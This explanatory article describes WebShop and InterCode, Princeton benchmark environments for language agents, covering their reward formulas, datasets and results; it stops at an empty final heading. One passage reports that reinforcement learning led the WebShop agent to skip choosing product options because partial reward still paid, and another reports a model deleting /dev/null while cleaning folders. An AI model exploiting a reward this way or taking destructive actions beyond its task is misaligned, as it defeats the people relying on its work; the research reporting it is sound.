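# WebShop and InterCode: Karthik Narasimhan's interactive environments for language agents

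## Why Narasimhan's group built environments for language agents

WebShop and InterCode are software environments for training and testing language agents. In a language agent, a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. WebShop (2022) is a simulated online store in which an agent must find and buy the product described in a written request. InterCode (2023) is a framework in which an agent writes code, runs it in an isolated container, gets the result and tries again.

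WebShop and InterCode both came out of Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton University. Shunyu Yao, then Narasimhan's doctoral student, and Howard Chen were equal first authors of WebShop, and John Yang was a coauthor. Yang was the first author of InterCode, which he wrote with Akshara Prabhakar, Narasimhan and Yao.

### The loop between agent and environment

An environment is the program that an agent acts in. One attempt at one task is an episode, and it starts with an instruction. An example in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent shops for them as a person would. It types a few words into the store's search bar, looks over the results, opens a likely pair, reads the details, perhaps goes back to compare another, picks the color and buys. Each search or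 click is an action, and the page that comes back is an observation. When the agent clicks the buy button, the episode ends and the environment computes a reward from 0 to 1, based on how well the purchase fits the request.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same loop to programming. The agent's actions are pieces of code, and its observations are execution feedback, meaning the output or error messages the code produces when it runs. The episode ends when the agent sends the keyword "submit".

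WebShop and InterCode both treat the agent's interaction with its environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing everything relevant to those decisions.

| Part | In WebShop | In InterCode |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, U | shopping requests in plain English | coding tasks in plain English |
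| States, S | the current web page: search, results, item or item details | the contents of the container, such as files or database tables |
| Actions, A | a text search, or a click on a button | code, or "submit" |
| Observations, O | the page and the instruction, as the agent sees them | output and error messages |
| Transitions, T: S × A → S | which page follows a search or click | what the code changes when it runs |
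| Reward, R: S × A → [0, 1] | how well the purchase fits the request | how well the work matches a reference answer or passes tests |

The transition function T takes a state and an action and gives the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. WebShop's transitions, including searches, are also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same pages and another laboratory can repeat a run exactly.

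"Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the environment. A shopper sees one page at a time from a very large store. WebShop's agent also never sees the list of attributes attached to each product, such as "waterproof" or "soft sole", although the reward depends on them, so it has to infer from a seller's untidy description whether a shoe is waterproof. Similarly, when a programmer runs a command that moves a file, it may print nothing, and the programmer has to run another command, such as one that lists the folder, to see what changed. In both settings, a good agent sometimes acts just to gather information, by opening a product page or printing a table before it commits to an answer.

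### Two training methods and a prompting method

The formalism describes the agent's situation but not how the agent learns to choose well. One way is imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. For WebShop, the researchers collected more than 1,600 demonstrations from human shoppers, which a model could use to learn what a person would search for or click next.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model tries actions itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that brought a higher reward. In *Opening the Door to Our World*, an interview for Princeton's computer science department (Hulette, 2019), Narasimhan says the machine has to "interact with the world, make its own mistakes, and adjust its understanding accordingly". He liked that it could learn from "weak, delayed forms of supervision", such as a score in a game, while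 most language research needed people to label large amounts of data. But the method takes a great many attempts, too many to pay people to grade, so it matters a great deal how an environment computes its reward.

ReAct, which Yao, Narasimhan and coauthors introduced in 2022, is a prompting method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. Its basic form needs no training. According to the lecture slides in Princeton NLP's *Language Agents* (2026), the model reads an observation along with everything that came before it, writes a thought in ordinary language, chooses an action based on that thought, and receives the next observation from the environment. The thought changes only the text that the model reads when it chooses its next step, not the environment itself. Adding thoughts to actions raised the share of tasks that Google's PaLM-540B completed from 30.1% to 40%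 on WebShop, and from 45% to 71% on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores.

In *Language Agents*, a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Yao traced the idea to text adventure games. Reinforcement learning agents tried commands in those games for millions of steps and still played badly. A person who meets a monster thinks that the sword in the next room might be useful, and goes to get it first. Yao wanted the agent to do the same.

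### From text games to the web

Narasimhan's own research had started with text games. His homepage lists Text-DQN, an agent for such games, from 2015, when he was a doctoral student at MIT. He spent 2017–18 at OpenAI, where he worked on the first GPT model, and then joined Princeton. On his homepage, he describes his aim as building agents that learn from "both their own experience and existing human knowledge". He had made the case for learning from experience to Hulette in 2019, using the word "cup" as his example. Knowing what a cup is means knowing its shape, that it holds liquid and that it can break, and for this, he said, "it is not enough to learn just from textual corpora". He suggested that a system that could also interact with its surroundings might understand language better.

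A text game is a simple interactive environment in which the player reads a description of a room and types a command such as "move rug". Useful commands are hard for an agent to find because there are so many possible ones. Yao (2024) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Language Agents*, that the game Zork1 recognizes 697 words, which makes more than 200 billion four-word commands, and almost none of them do anything. In 2020, Yao, Narasimhan and coauthors developed CALM to address this problem. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on records of human play to propose sensible commands, and a reinforcement learning agent chose among them. Across 28 games that the language model had not seen, the combination reached a normalized score of 9.4%, compared with 5.6% for the best earlier agent that played without built-in hints.

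A second experiment cast doubt on what such scores meant. Yao and his coauthors replaced every observation and command with a hash, a meaningless string such as 0x6fc2204, so that the agent could no longer read them. The reinforcement learning agent's average score over 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. The agent had been memorizing the games, using words only to recognize places it had been. Other agents may not play that way, but the result shows that a small, closed game can reward an agent that understands no language. Researchers could not easily make the games bigger, because a good one takes experts about a year to write, by Yao's estimate on the podcast.

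Robots and conversations with people are too open-ended for an agent to memorize, but learning from them is slow and expensive. In his 2022 talk *Towards autonomous interaction with the world wide web*, Narasimhan called the web "the perfect balance between the two". It holds an enormous amount of text that people wrote for their own purposes, and an agent that can use the web could take over real chores.

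Yao and colleagues describe the shortcomings of web tasks that other researchers had already built. In WikiNav, an agent could only follow a link or stop. World of Bits, a 2017 benchmark, gave agents small web pages to operate with individual mouse movements and keystrokes, and an episode rarely covered more than a few pages. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system, searched the web more freely and for longer, but people had to judge its answers.

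Yao and colleagues drew two requirements for an environment from these gaps. Its language should be as rich as in real use, and researchers should be able to collect it at scale. Its feedback should be well defined and computable by a program, so that learning does not depend on costly human judgment. The web meets the first requirement but not the second, because real stores don't give an agent feedback on whether it bought the shoes that somebody had in mind. Yao and colleagues therefore built WebShop, a simulated store that can give this feedback because its builders know which product each request describes.

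In Snorkel AI's *Karthik Narasimhan*, a profile in his own words, Narasimhan later went further and credited WebShop with having "introduced the idea of web-based AI agents" that work on realistic sites. The earlier World of Bits casts doubt on that claim. It recorded the traffic of four airline websites so that agents could practice booking flights, though any request missing from the recordings ended the episode with no reward. WebShop added room to search, compare and go back among a great many products, with an automatic score at the end.

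### The same argument for code

It is easier to see that programming meets the second requirement, because running code gives an exact result. Yang and colleagues start from the observation that people program by writing something, running it, looking at what happened and fixing it. The usual tests of language models left most of this out. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, give the model a description and grade the program it writes in a single pass. An early typo can ruin everything after it, and the model has no chance to fix it. The model also has no contact with the machine that will run the code, and a person has little opportunity to step in.

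On the podcast, Yao described the period in stronger terms, saying that "literally nobody was working on coding". He then qualified this, and Yang and colleagues cite several projects that had already used execution feedback. They objected that each project had its own compiler, type of feedback and rules about human help, so no one could compare the results. InterCode was meant to be a common format for turning any set of coding problems into an interactive task.

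Yang and colleagues took InterCode's problems from existing collections, including MBPP, so the problems themselves were not much harder. Yao told Latent Space that this soon became the bottleneck. He estimated that models' scores on such tests had risen from about 20% in 2021 to about 95% in 2023.

### The benchmarks that followed

Yao describes InterCode as the first and least famous of three connected works. SWE-bench, from 2023, addressed the need for real problems. The model receives a copy of a project and a bug report or request from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, and must write a change that passes the project's tests. SWE-agent, from 2024, is an agent for solving those problems, and its designers focused on its tools. An ordinary terminal shows no feedback after an edit, so they gave the agent a modified one that reports, for instance, when an edit has introduced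 a syntax error.

The success of SWE-bench made Yao more critical of WebShop. He argued in the interview that a benchmark has to be easy to grade, practical and possible to extend, and that it is hard to have all of these at once. WebShop did well on grading and size, but "the practicality is not as high as actually just using GitHub issues", because its shopping requests were invented for the test. The criticism is fair, since workers wrote the requests to fit products that the researchers had already picked, while people file GitHub issues because they want something fixed.

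TAU-bench, from 2024, tests whether an agent can reliably serve a customer, played by another language model, while following company policy. It came from work with Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, where Narasimhan was head of research from 2023 to 2025. Yao contrasted customer service, where an agent has to get simple requests right 99 times in 100, with the search for a mathematical proof, where one success in a hundred attempts is enough. Victor Barres, a researcher at Sierra, says the hard part is carrying out complicated tasks with tools while holding a long, coherent conversation.

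Reliability is also the subject of Narasimhan's current project on software engineering agents. On its page *Karthik Narasimhan*, Schmidt Sciences, which supports the project, describes plans for benchmarks, tests and metrics of how reliably and consistently these agents work. According to lecture slides from Princeton NLP, an agent makes a chain of decisions, so one early mistaken belief can lead to deleted emails or an emptied bank account. The project will look in particular for potential catastrophic failures. It is modeled on ToolEmu, a 2023 method in which a language model imitates the tools an agent calls, so that researchers can observe dangerous mistakes without real damage.

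## WebShop: a simulated store that scores each purchase

WebShop looks and works like a small version of Amazon and uses listings taken from Amazon. Yao and colleagues first described it in July 2022, along with agents they had trained in it.

### Products, requests and pages

The researchers used a scraping service, which downloads web pages automatically, to collect 1,181,436 products in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. The listings keep the sellers' own wording and average about 263 words. Many products have options such as size, color or flavor, and the catalog contains 842,849 different options.

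The hidden attributes came from the product listings. A program looked for two-word phrases that stood out in the titles and descriptions of each category. The researchers read the top 200 phrases per category and removed the ones that made no sense or were too vague. They kept "dry skin", because a cream can be good for dry skin, and removed "oz ml" and "hair color". This left 670 attributes, with an average of about three per product.

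Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the requests for 15 cents each. A worker saw a product's title, category, attributes and options and wrote a request for it without copying too much of the title. The researchers added a price limit somewhat above the product's price. The final set has 12,087 requests of about 16 words each. The product that the worker saw is always a right answer, so every request has at least one in the store.

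According to *ExpeL* (2023), which describes an agent that learns from its own past attempts, WebShop's original code draws item prices and price limits at random from a range, so both can vary between runs. *ExpeL* uses the average value instead to make its runs repeatable.

WebShop's search engine compares the words in a query with the words in the listings and always returns the 50 best matches, on five pages of ten. If an agent types in the whole request, the target product appears on the first page in nearly a third of cases, but in more than half it isn't among the 50 results. A good agent has to rephrase the request in words that a seller might have used.

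An episode begins on the search page, where the agent types a query. The search leads to a results page, and from there the agent can open an item page, which shows the product's price and options. Item-detail pages contain the seller's longer description. On every page except the search page, the agent chooses a button, such as a product title, an option, "back to search" or "buy". Researchers write these two kinds of action as search[red shoes] and choose[size 9]. People can use the store in an ordinary browser, while models usually receive a simplified text version of the same pages.

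Anyone who compares WebShop scores should check how large the store was. The code that Yao and colleagues released loads only 1,000 products unless the user switches on the full catalog. In the small store, 50 search results cover a twentieth of the products, which makes the right one much easier to find.

### How the reward works

When the agent buys a product, the environment computes the reward r from this formula:

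r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U stands for what the request asks for and Y for what the agent bought. The numerator counts the requested attributes that the product has and the requested options that the agent picked, plus one if the price is within the limit. The denominator is the highest count possible. The multiplier r_type lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong kind of product.

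In the request for black-and-blue sneakers, the worker's phrases "good in rain weather" and "puffy soles" correspond to two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole". The request also has one option, the color, and a price limit of 90 dollars, so a purchase can earn up to four points. If the agent buys soft-soled sneakers in the right color and price range that aren't waterproof, it gets three of the four points, or 0.75. That 0.75 counts toward the task score, but the purchase counts as a failure in the success rate. If the agent also doesn't click the color, the reward drops to 0.5. A different pair of sneakers from the one the worker saw can still earn the full 1.0 if it meets all four requirements.

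The score includes a type multiplier because very different products can share attributes. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. An agent that buys one when asked for the other shouldn't get full marks, so the environment also compares the categories of the purchased and requested products and the nouns in their titles.

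The formula for this multiplier in the paper's appendix contains an error. As printed, it halves the reward when the titles overlap by more than 0.2 and the categories match, which is exactly what happens with a good purchase. Even the product that the worker had in mind could earn no more than 0.5. *ExpeL* gives the condition the other way round, and so does *ShopSimulator* (2026), which describes a newer simulated shop with a reward modeled on WebShop's code. In that version, the multiplier is 1 if at least one of these is true:

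- the same initial search query had turned up both products
- their category paths on Amazon share at least two levels
- their titles overlap by more than 0.2

Otherwise the multiplier is 0.5. But a title overlap below 0.1 always lowers it to 0.1, and no overlap makes the whole reward zero.

The title rule can give a sensible purchase a low score. In one logged episode, the request was for a fluoride-free toothpaste under 40 dollars, and the shopper bought one for 9.22 dollars. Its title overlapped with the target's by only 6%, so the rule reduced the reward from 0.67 to 0.07.

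### The first agents and the human shoppers

Yao and colleagues set aside 500 requests for testing and used the rest for training and tuning. They compared three agents, all of which predate today's large language models.

The simplest was a rule baseline. It typed the whole request into the search bar and bought the first result without picking any options.

The imitation learning agent combined two small language models. BART learned to write search queries from 1,421 searches that people made in 1,012 recorded episodes, and BERT learned which button to click from 9,558 human choices.

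The researchers trained the third agent further with reinforcement learning, updating BERT based on rewards from 100,000 steps in the store. They didn't train BART further, because training a model on rewards can make its language drift away from normal English. BART generated ten queries, and BERT selected one.

The human shoppers were Mechanical Turk workers who had averaged a reward above 0.75 on five trial tasks. Thirteen people passed, and the researchers classed the top seven as experts. In the table, the attribute, option, type and price columns give each shopper's score out of 100 on those parts of the reward.

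| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Attributes | Options | Type | Price | Pages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% | 66.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 3.0 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 74.0 | 38.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 4.5 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 81.8 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 11.3 |

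The experts succeeded about twice as often as the best agent, and their biggest lead was in choosing options. One request was for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human shopper searched in those words, didn't like the product they found, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which is closer to how sellers write. The shopper's purchase earned the full reward. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size, earning a reward of 0.2.

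People's results varied widely, however. Eight workers, including five of the experts, took the test and together succeeded in 50% of tasks. The best worker succeeded in 69.5%, while the worst succeeded in 10% and had a task score of 45.8, almost the same as the rule baseline. Yao and colleagues attributed many human failures to impatience, such as buying the first promising item without checking that it came in the right version.

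### Why the score rose but success did not

Reinforcement learning raised the task score from 59.9 to 62.4, but the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. After this training, the agent visited about half as many pages as before, and in every test episode it made only one search and opened one product. It got better at finding the right type of product with the right attributes at an acceptable price, but it picked the right options less often.

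An agent that buys roughly the right sneakers without choosing a color still gets a reward of 0.75, which makes skipping the color a reasonable strategy. If it does this reliably, its average reward can rise even though it completes no more requests. Such purchases don't count toward the success rate.

The drop in success is too small to mean much by itself, since the imitation agent's success rate varied by about 2.4 points between training runs. The gain in task score is also not much larger than the variation between runs. The change in behavior is much clearer, and Yao and colleagues suggested giving agents an extra reward for exploring.

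The researchers also removed parts of the imitation agent to see which ones mattered. Without BERT's earlier training on ordinary text, the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. Replacing BART's queries with the plain request lowered performance by only about three points. Removing the product images made almost no difference, which makes sense because the requests and the reward use only text. Giving the agent a record of its last five actions and one earlier page slightly lowered the task score, to 57.3, apparently because small models like these couldn't make good use of a memory.

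### Searching and choosing

An agent can fail because its search doesn't return a suitable product, or because it doesn't choose a suitable product that the search did return. To separate these two causes, Yao and colleagues built a choice oracle, a program with access to the hidden attributes and the reward. The oracle takes a search query, tries every product in the results and buys the one with the highest reward.

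The oracle raised the success rate from 9.6% to 52.6% with the rule baseline's query, and from 29.1% to 57.6% with the imitation agent's queries. So in more than half of the tasks, the imitation agent's search was good enough for a perfect purchase, and its main weakness was choosing what to buy.

The oracle reached 61.0% with the experts' last queries, barely more than the experts' own 59.6%, and Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that people already chose well. But Yang (2023), in *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, reports both this result and a second test, in which the oracle tried every combination of options, such as each size in each color. It succeeded in 85.4% of tasks with the plain request and in 87.8% with the experts' last queries. By this measure, the experts also missed many perfect purchases that were available to them.

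The stronger oracle's results also show that a request often has several right answers. Searching with the plain request fails to bring up the target product more than half of the time, yet the oracle found a perfect purchase in 85.4% of tasks. So some other product must have earned the full reward in at least a third of tasks.

### The test on Amazon and eBay

To test whether agents could use what they learned in WebShop on real stores, Yao and colleagues ran them on Amazon and eBay with 100 of the test requests and no further training. A script turned each page into WebShop's simplified text, then turned the agent's choice back into a web address. The agents could search and open products on the real sites, but the script recorded any click on an option or the buy button for scoring instead of sending it, so they never ordered anything. The researchers then scored these choices by hand,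 using WebShop's formula.

| Shopper | WebShop: score / success | Amazon: score / success | eBay: score / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents did nearly as well on Amazon as in WebShop and somewhat worse on eBay, which is good evidence that they had learned more than the quirks of one search engine. Their lead over the rule baseline is less certain. On Amazon they beat it by only six to eight purchases in 100, a gap that could be partly luck. The baseline's success rate there was double its rate in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. On eBay the agents' lead was 14 purchases in 100, although eBay's search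 sometimes found nothing for a long query and the site lacked some of WebShop's goods, such as food.

People still did much better than the agents, but they took 815 seconds per task on average, while the trained agents took less than eight seconds on Amazon.

### Checking the reward by hand

WebShop was designed to work without human graders, so it matters whether its automatic reward agrees with them. Yao and colleagues took 100 episodes from average workers and 100 from experts and rescored them by hand, without looking at the automatic scores. They kept the formula but accepted synonyms, so a product described as "easy carry" earned the point when the request called for something lightweight. They were stricter about options, giving no credit for the color if a shopper picked blue when cyan was requested and available.

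Hand scoring and automatic scoring gave average workers nearly the same score, 76.3 and 74.9. The gap was much wider for experts, who scored 89.9 by hand and 81.5 automatically. The automatic reward required exact matches, so it missed synonyms and similar wording.

The experts' task score of 82.1 in the main results is therefore probably about eight points too low. Their success rate of 59.6% is probably too low as well, because a single missed synonym is enough to make a perfect purchase count as a failure. The researchers didn't publish a success rate based on the hand scores, so the size of that error is unclear. They also checked only purchases by people, so the agents' scores may be too low by a different amount. If skilled shoppers lose more points than others, as this check suggests, the real gap between people and agents was wider than the published one.

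Yao and colleagues describe the automatic reward as "a reasonably close lower bound", and in their sample it never exceeded the hand score. But the reward can be too generous. In another logged purchase, the request was for a medium T-shirt with long sleeves, and a shirt with "Short Sleeve" in its title received a reward of 1.0.

### The proposed second version

Yang described a second version of WebShop that addresses these complaints. Its reward accepts synonyms and similar wording, and searches the whole product description for anything missing from the attribute list. On the same expert episodes, the new reward gave 87.7, much closer to the hand score of 89.9. It never scored a purchase higher than the human graders did. Some mismatches remained, for example when one text had "three" and the other "3", or when the program failed to distinguish "blue" the color from "blue" the mood.

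The released code may already do some of this. *ShopSimulator* describes WebShop's reward as matching words approximately and searching the title and description for missing attributes. Scores from that code may therefore be a little higher than exact matching would give.

Yang also wanted to make the store more realistic. He asked 75 people to complete a WebShop task and tell him what information was missing. They mentioned customer ratings and reviews 53 times, similar products 41 times and frequently asked questions 37 times. In response, he and his coauthors added a page of reviews to each product.

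The hardest problem was keeping the store up to date. Scraping more products was easy, but people had to label their attributes and write the requests, which is why the store had only 12,087 requests for 1.18 million products. Yang trained the language model T5 to label the attributes instead. After 2,000 examples, the largest version he tested agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. He hoped to automate the requests too, but he expected that a model trained to write them might reuse a few fixed templates.

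## InterCode: writing code, running it and trying again

InterCode needed much less new labeling than WebShop, because its requests and answers came from existing collections.

### What a task designer supplies

To set up a task, a designer gives InterCode a Dockerfile, a dataset and a reward function. The Dockerfile is a text file that specifies what to install in the container and which files to create there. Each entry in the dataset has a request in plain English and a gold answer, usually a command that produces the right result.

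By default, InterCode gives a reward of 1 if the agent's output and changes match those of the gold command exactly, and 0 otherwise. A designer who wants to give partial credit can write a custom reward function that examines all of the agent's actions and the container. The Bash, SQL and Python versions each took fewer than 200 lines of code.

InterCode has the same interface as OpenAI Gym, a library of reinforcement learning environments. A program calls "reset" to begin an episode and then "step" with each action. The step function runs the agent's code with a time limit and returns the output. If the action is "submit", it returns the final reward instead. The example script on the InterCode package page takes commands from the keyboard instead of a model, so a person can work through the tasks.

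The container also protects the computer it runs on. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to remove some empty folders (*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, 2025). The model's command also deleted /dev/null, a special file that many Linux programs rely on. This corrupted the container, and the software started a new one.

### One SQL question from start to finish

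SQL is a language for getting information out of databases. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent has to find the first name and age of students who have a dog but no cat. It doesn't know what the database contains, so it starts with the command SHOW TABLES. The observation lists three tables: has_pet, pets and Student.

The agent then runs DESC has_pet, which returns the names and types of that table's columns. One column, StuID, holds student numbers, which lets the agent match pets to students. The agent writes a SELECT query, the database returns the single record ('Tracy', 19), and the agent sends "submit". The environment compares the output of this last query with the output of the gold command.

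### The Bash, SQL and Python versions

The SQL version has 1,034 questions about 20 databases. They come from Spider, a collection for testing how well models translate English questions into SQL. None of the gold commands changes any data, so Yang and colleagues didn't need to restore the databases between episodes.

Bash is the usual command language of Linux terminals. The Bash version took more work because its source, NL2Bash, pairs commands with English descriptions but has no files for the commands to act on. Yang and colleagues started with 1,000 commands that each combined at least four utilities, such as find and sort. They dropped those their container couldn't support, added specific file and folder names to vague requests, and built three file systems for three groups of requests. A fourth group works with any file system. They counted 200 tasks in the end. Some ask for information,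 such as the number of files in a folder, and others ask for a change, such as moving a folder.

The Python version uses 117 unchanged problems from MBPP. The agent can try out code and write its own tests before it submits a function. The reward is the share of MBPP's tests that the function passes, so passing two out of three earns 0.67. Yang and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments only on SQL and Bash.

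### How InterCode scores a database query

The SQL reward depends on which records the agent's last query returned and in what order:

r = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1) / 2

A is the agent's list of records and G is the gold list. The fraction is the number of records the lists share divided by the total in both lists, counting shared records once. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each list has five records. Both include two copies of (Ross, 29) and one of (Rachel, 27), and the other two records in each list have no match. The lists share three records out of seven, so the reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the attempt counts as a failure in the success rate.

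Kendall's τ measures whether the shared records are in the same order. It is the number of pairs of records in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. If an agent returns the right three records but swaps two neighbors, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is 1/3 and the reward is 0.67. The reward for a complete list in reverse order is 0.

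The formula counts order even when a question doesn't ask for a particular one. The columns must also be in the right order, so an agent that returned (19, 'Tracy') instead of ('Tracy', 19) would get no credit.

### How InterCode scores a Bash command

A Bash command can print something, change files or do both. The reward therefore has three parts:

r = 0.34 × s + 0.33 × (1 − erf(m)) + 0.33 × c

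The first part, s, is the similarity between the words in the agent's last output and those in the gold output, from 0 to 1. The second, m, is the number of file changes that only the agent or only the gold command made, so it includes both needless and missed changes. The error function, erf, turns this count into a penalty between 0 and 1. The last part, c, is the share of the changes common to both that have the right contents, or 1 if there are no common changes. Yang and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary.

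If an agent does everything right but leaves behind one unnecessary file, m is 1. Since erf(1) is about 0.84, the second part of the reward drops from 0.33 to 0.05, and the total reward is about 0.72. The table shows this case and others.

| What the agent did | Output | Missed or needless changes | Correct contents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
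| One needless change, all else right | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Two needless changes, all else right | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Changed the right file, but wrongly | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Answered a question about files completely wrongly | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The partial rewards are not very informative. A completely wrong answer to a question earns 0.66 as long as the agent leaves the files alone, and after the first needless change to the files, further ones barely lower the reward. An average of these rewards would make a poor agent look fairly good, so the success rate is the better measure for Bash.

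### The 2023 results

Yang and colleagues tested seven language models without training them further. In the "Single Turn" setting, a model wrote one command and the environment scored it. In "Try Again", the model had up to ten turns and received the output after each turn. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, up to ten | Bash, one turn | Bash, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
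| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 7.4 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| text-bison (Google) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| chat-bison (Google) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |

All of these models are now old. The leaderboard on the project's website, InterCode (2023), has no entries after October 2023. Newer tests for agents that work in a terminal include Terminal-Bench. Its second version is live and its third is in development, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards*.

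Every model did better with more turns, but the gains on SQL were very uneven. With ten turns, GPT-4 solved eight times as many questions as before, while text-bison hardly improved. Even the better models stopped benefiting from extra turns after a while. In long episodes, they often repeated earlier commands or made small edits to a query that was wrong from the start. GPT-4 solved 87.5% of the easy SQL questions but only 52.4% of the hardest ones.

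### What caused the gain

In the one-turn SQL setting, the model received a question about students and pets without the names of the tables or columns, so it had to guess them. In "Try Again" it could look them up, and 60.3% of GPT-3.5's second actions included SHOW TABLES or DESC, usually after a first query had failed because it used an invented name.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving some models, at the start, the database schema, which describes the tables and their columns.

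| Model | One turn | Up to ten turns | One turn with schema | Up to ten turns with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| text-bison | 11.5% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| chat-bison | 7.9% | 9.9% | 49.2% | 54.9% |

With the schema, GPT-3.5's gain from extra turns shrank from 36.8 points to 4.9, and one attempt with the schema was much better than ten without it. Much of the original gain therefore came from learning the names of tables and columns. This is a real skill that programmers often need in an unfamiliar database. But the jump from 10.5% to 47.3% is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could fix a flawed query once it knew the names. Yang and colleagues wrote that models with the schema "still benefit greatly" from interaction, but the gains were only 2.5 to 5.7 points.

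The InterCode paper doesn't report a test of GPT-4 with the database schema provided. The project's website lists GPT-4 at 84.4% on SQL, well above the 73.7% in the paper's main results. It also lists GPT-3.5 at 72.82%, which matches GPT-3.5's score with the schema, so the GPT-4 run probably included the schema too. The website's scores for Google's models come from runs without the schema, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison.

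"Try Again" gave models another advantage by showing them their reward, as well as the output, after every command. They knew from the prompt that a reward closer to 1 meant a command closer to the right answer. The episode stopped as soon as the reward reached 1, so they never had to decide whether they were finished. A programmer at work sees error messages and output, but doesn't get a score based on the right answer.

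The grade alone wasn't enough, since text-bison also received it and gained just 1.4 points on SQL. Yang and colleagues didn't run "Try Again" with the reward hidden, so the reward's exact contribution is unknown, but their comparison with other prompting methods gives some idea.

### Why ReAct won on SQL and lost on Bash

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action, and with Plan & Solve, in which it writes a full plan and then carries it out. The model didn't see its reward under either method. With ReAct, the model decided when to submit, and with Plan & Solve, the episode ended when the model finished the plan.

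| Method with GPT-3.5 | SQL: success | SQL: average turns | SQL: failed commands | Bash: success | Bash: average turns | Bash: failed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Turn | 10.5% | 1 | – | 34.5% | 1 | – |
| Try Again | 47.3% | 7.25 | 46.4% | 46.5% | 6.15 | 24.9% |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 5.30 | 6.94% | 20.5% | 4.40 | 20.4% |
| Plan & Solve | 49.1% | 4.29 | 16.2% | 28.0% | 6.65 | 53.3% |

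ReAct's result on SQL is the best evidence that interaction helped. The model had neither the schema nor its reward, but still solved more than five times as many questions as with one turn. In one example, the task was to find which channel showed the episode "A Love of a Lifetime" and the name of the series. The "Try Again" agent kept inventing column names and used up its ten turns. The ReAct agent looked at the tables, found that the episode was on channel 700, then looked up that channel and got "Sky Radio". It submitted the right answer after seven steps.

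The thoughts may not account for all of ReAct's advantage over "Try Again". The ReAct prompt included worked examples, and in one of them the agent guesses a table name, gets an error and runs SHOW TABLES. The "Try Again" prompt had no worked examples, although it suggested using a command such as DESCRIBE to learn about the tables.

On Bash, GPT-3.5 did worse with ReAct than with a single attempt, and InterCode's scoring may explain part of this. InterCode grades the last output. A command that moves a file prints nothing, so if the agent then lists the folder to check that the file has moved, its last output no longer matches the gold command's empty output. This can't happen in the one-turn setting, where there is no second command, or in "Try Again", where the episode ends as soon as the agent gets full marks. So the gap between ReAct's 20.5% and Try Again's 46.5% doesn't show that writing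 thoughts makes a model worse at Bash.

The methods also succeeded on different tasks. Between them, ReAct and Plan & Solve solved 708 SQL questions, about 68% of the total, but only 407 of these were solved by both. Yang and colleagues tried combining Plan & Solve with "Try Again" on 44 SQL questions and got a success rate of 45.5%, no better than Plan & Solve had achieved on the full set.

To compare people with the models, the four researchers, who all knew SQL well, did 15 of the SQL tasks themselves and solved 13 (87%). They had ten turns per task and decided when to submit. Most of their errors were syntax mistakes in complicated queries. They also split tasks into steps more than the models did. To find the average weight of the breed that most dog owners have, a person might first look up the most popular breed and then query its average weight, while a model usually tried to do everything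 in one query. GPT-4's success rate was 73.7%, but 15 tasks are too few to tell whether the researchers were really better.

### The 2025 audit of the Bash tasks

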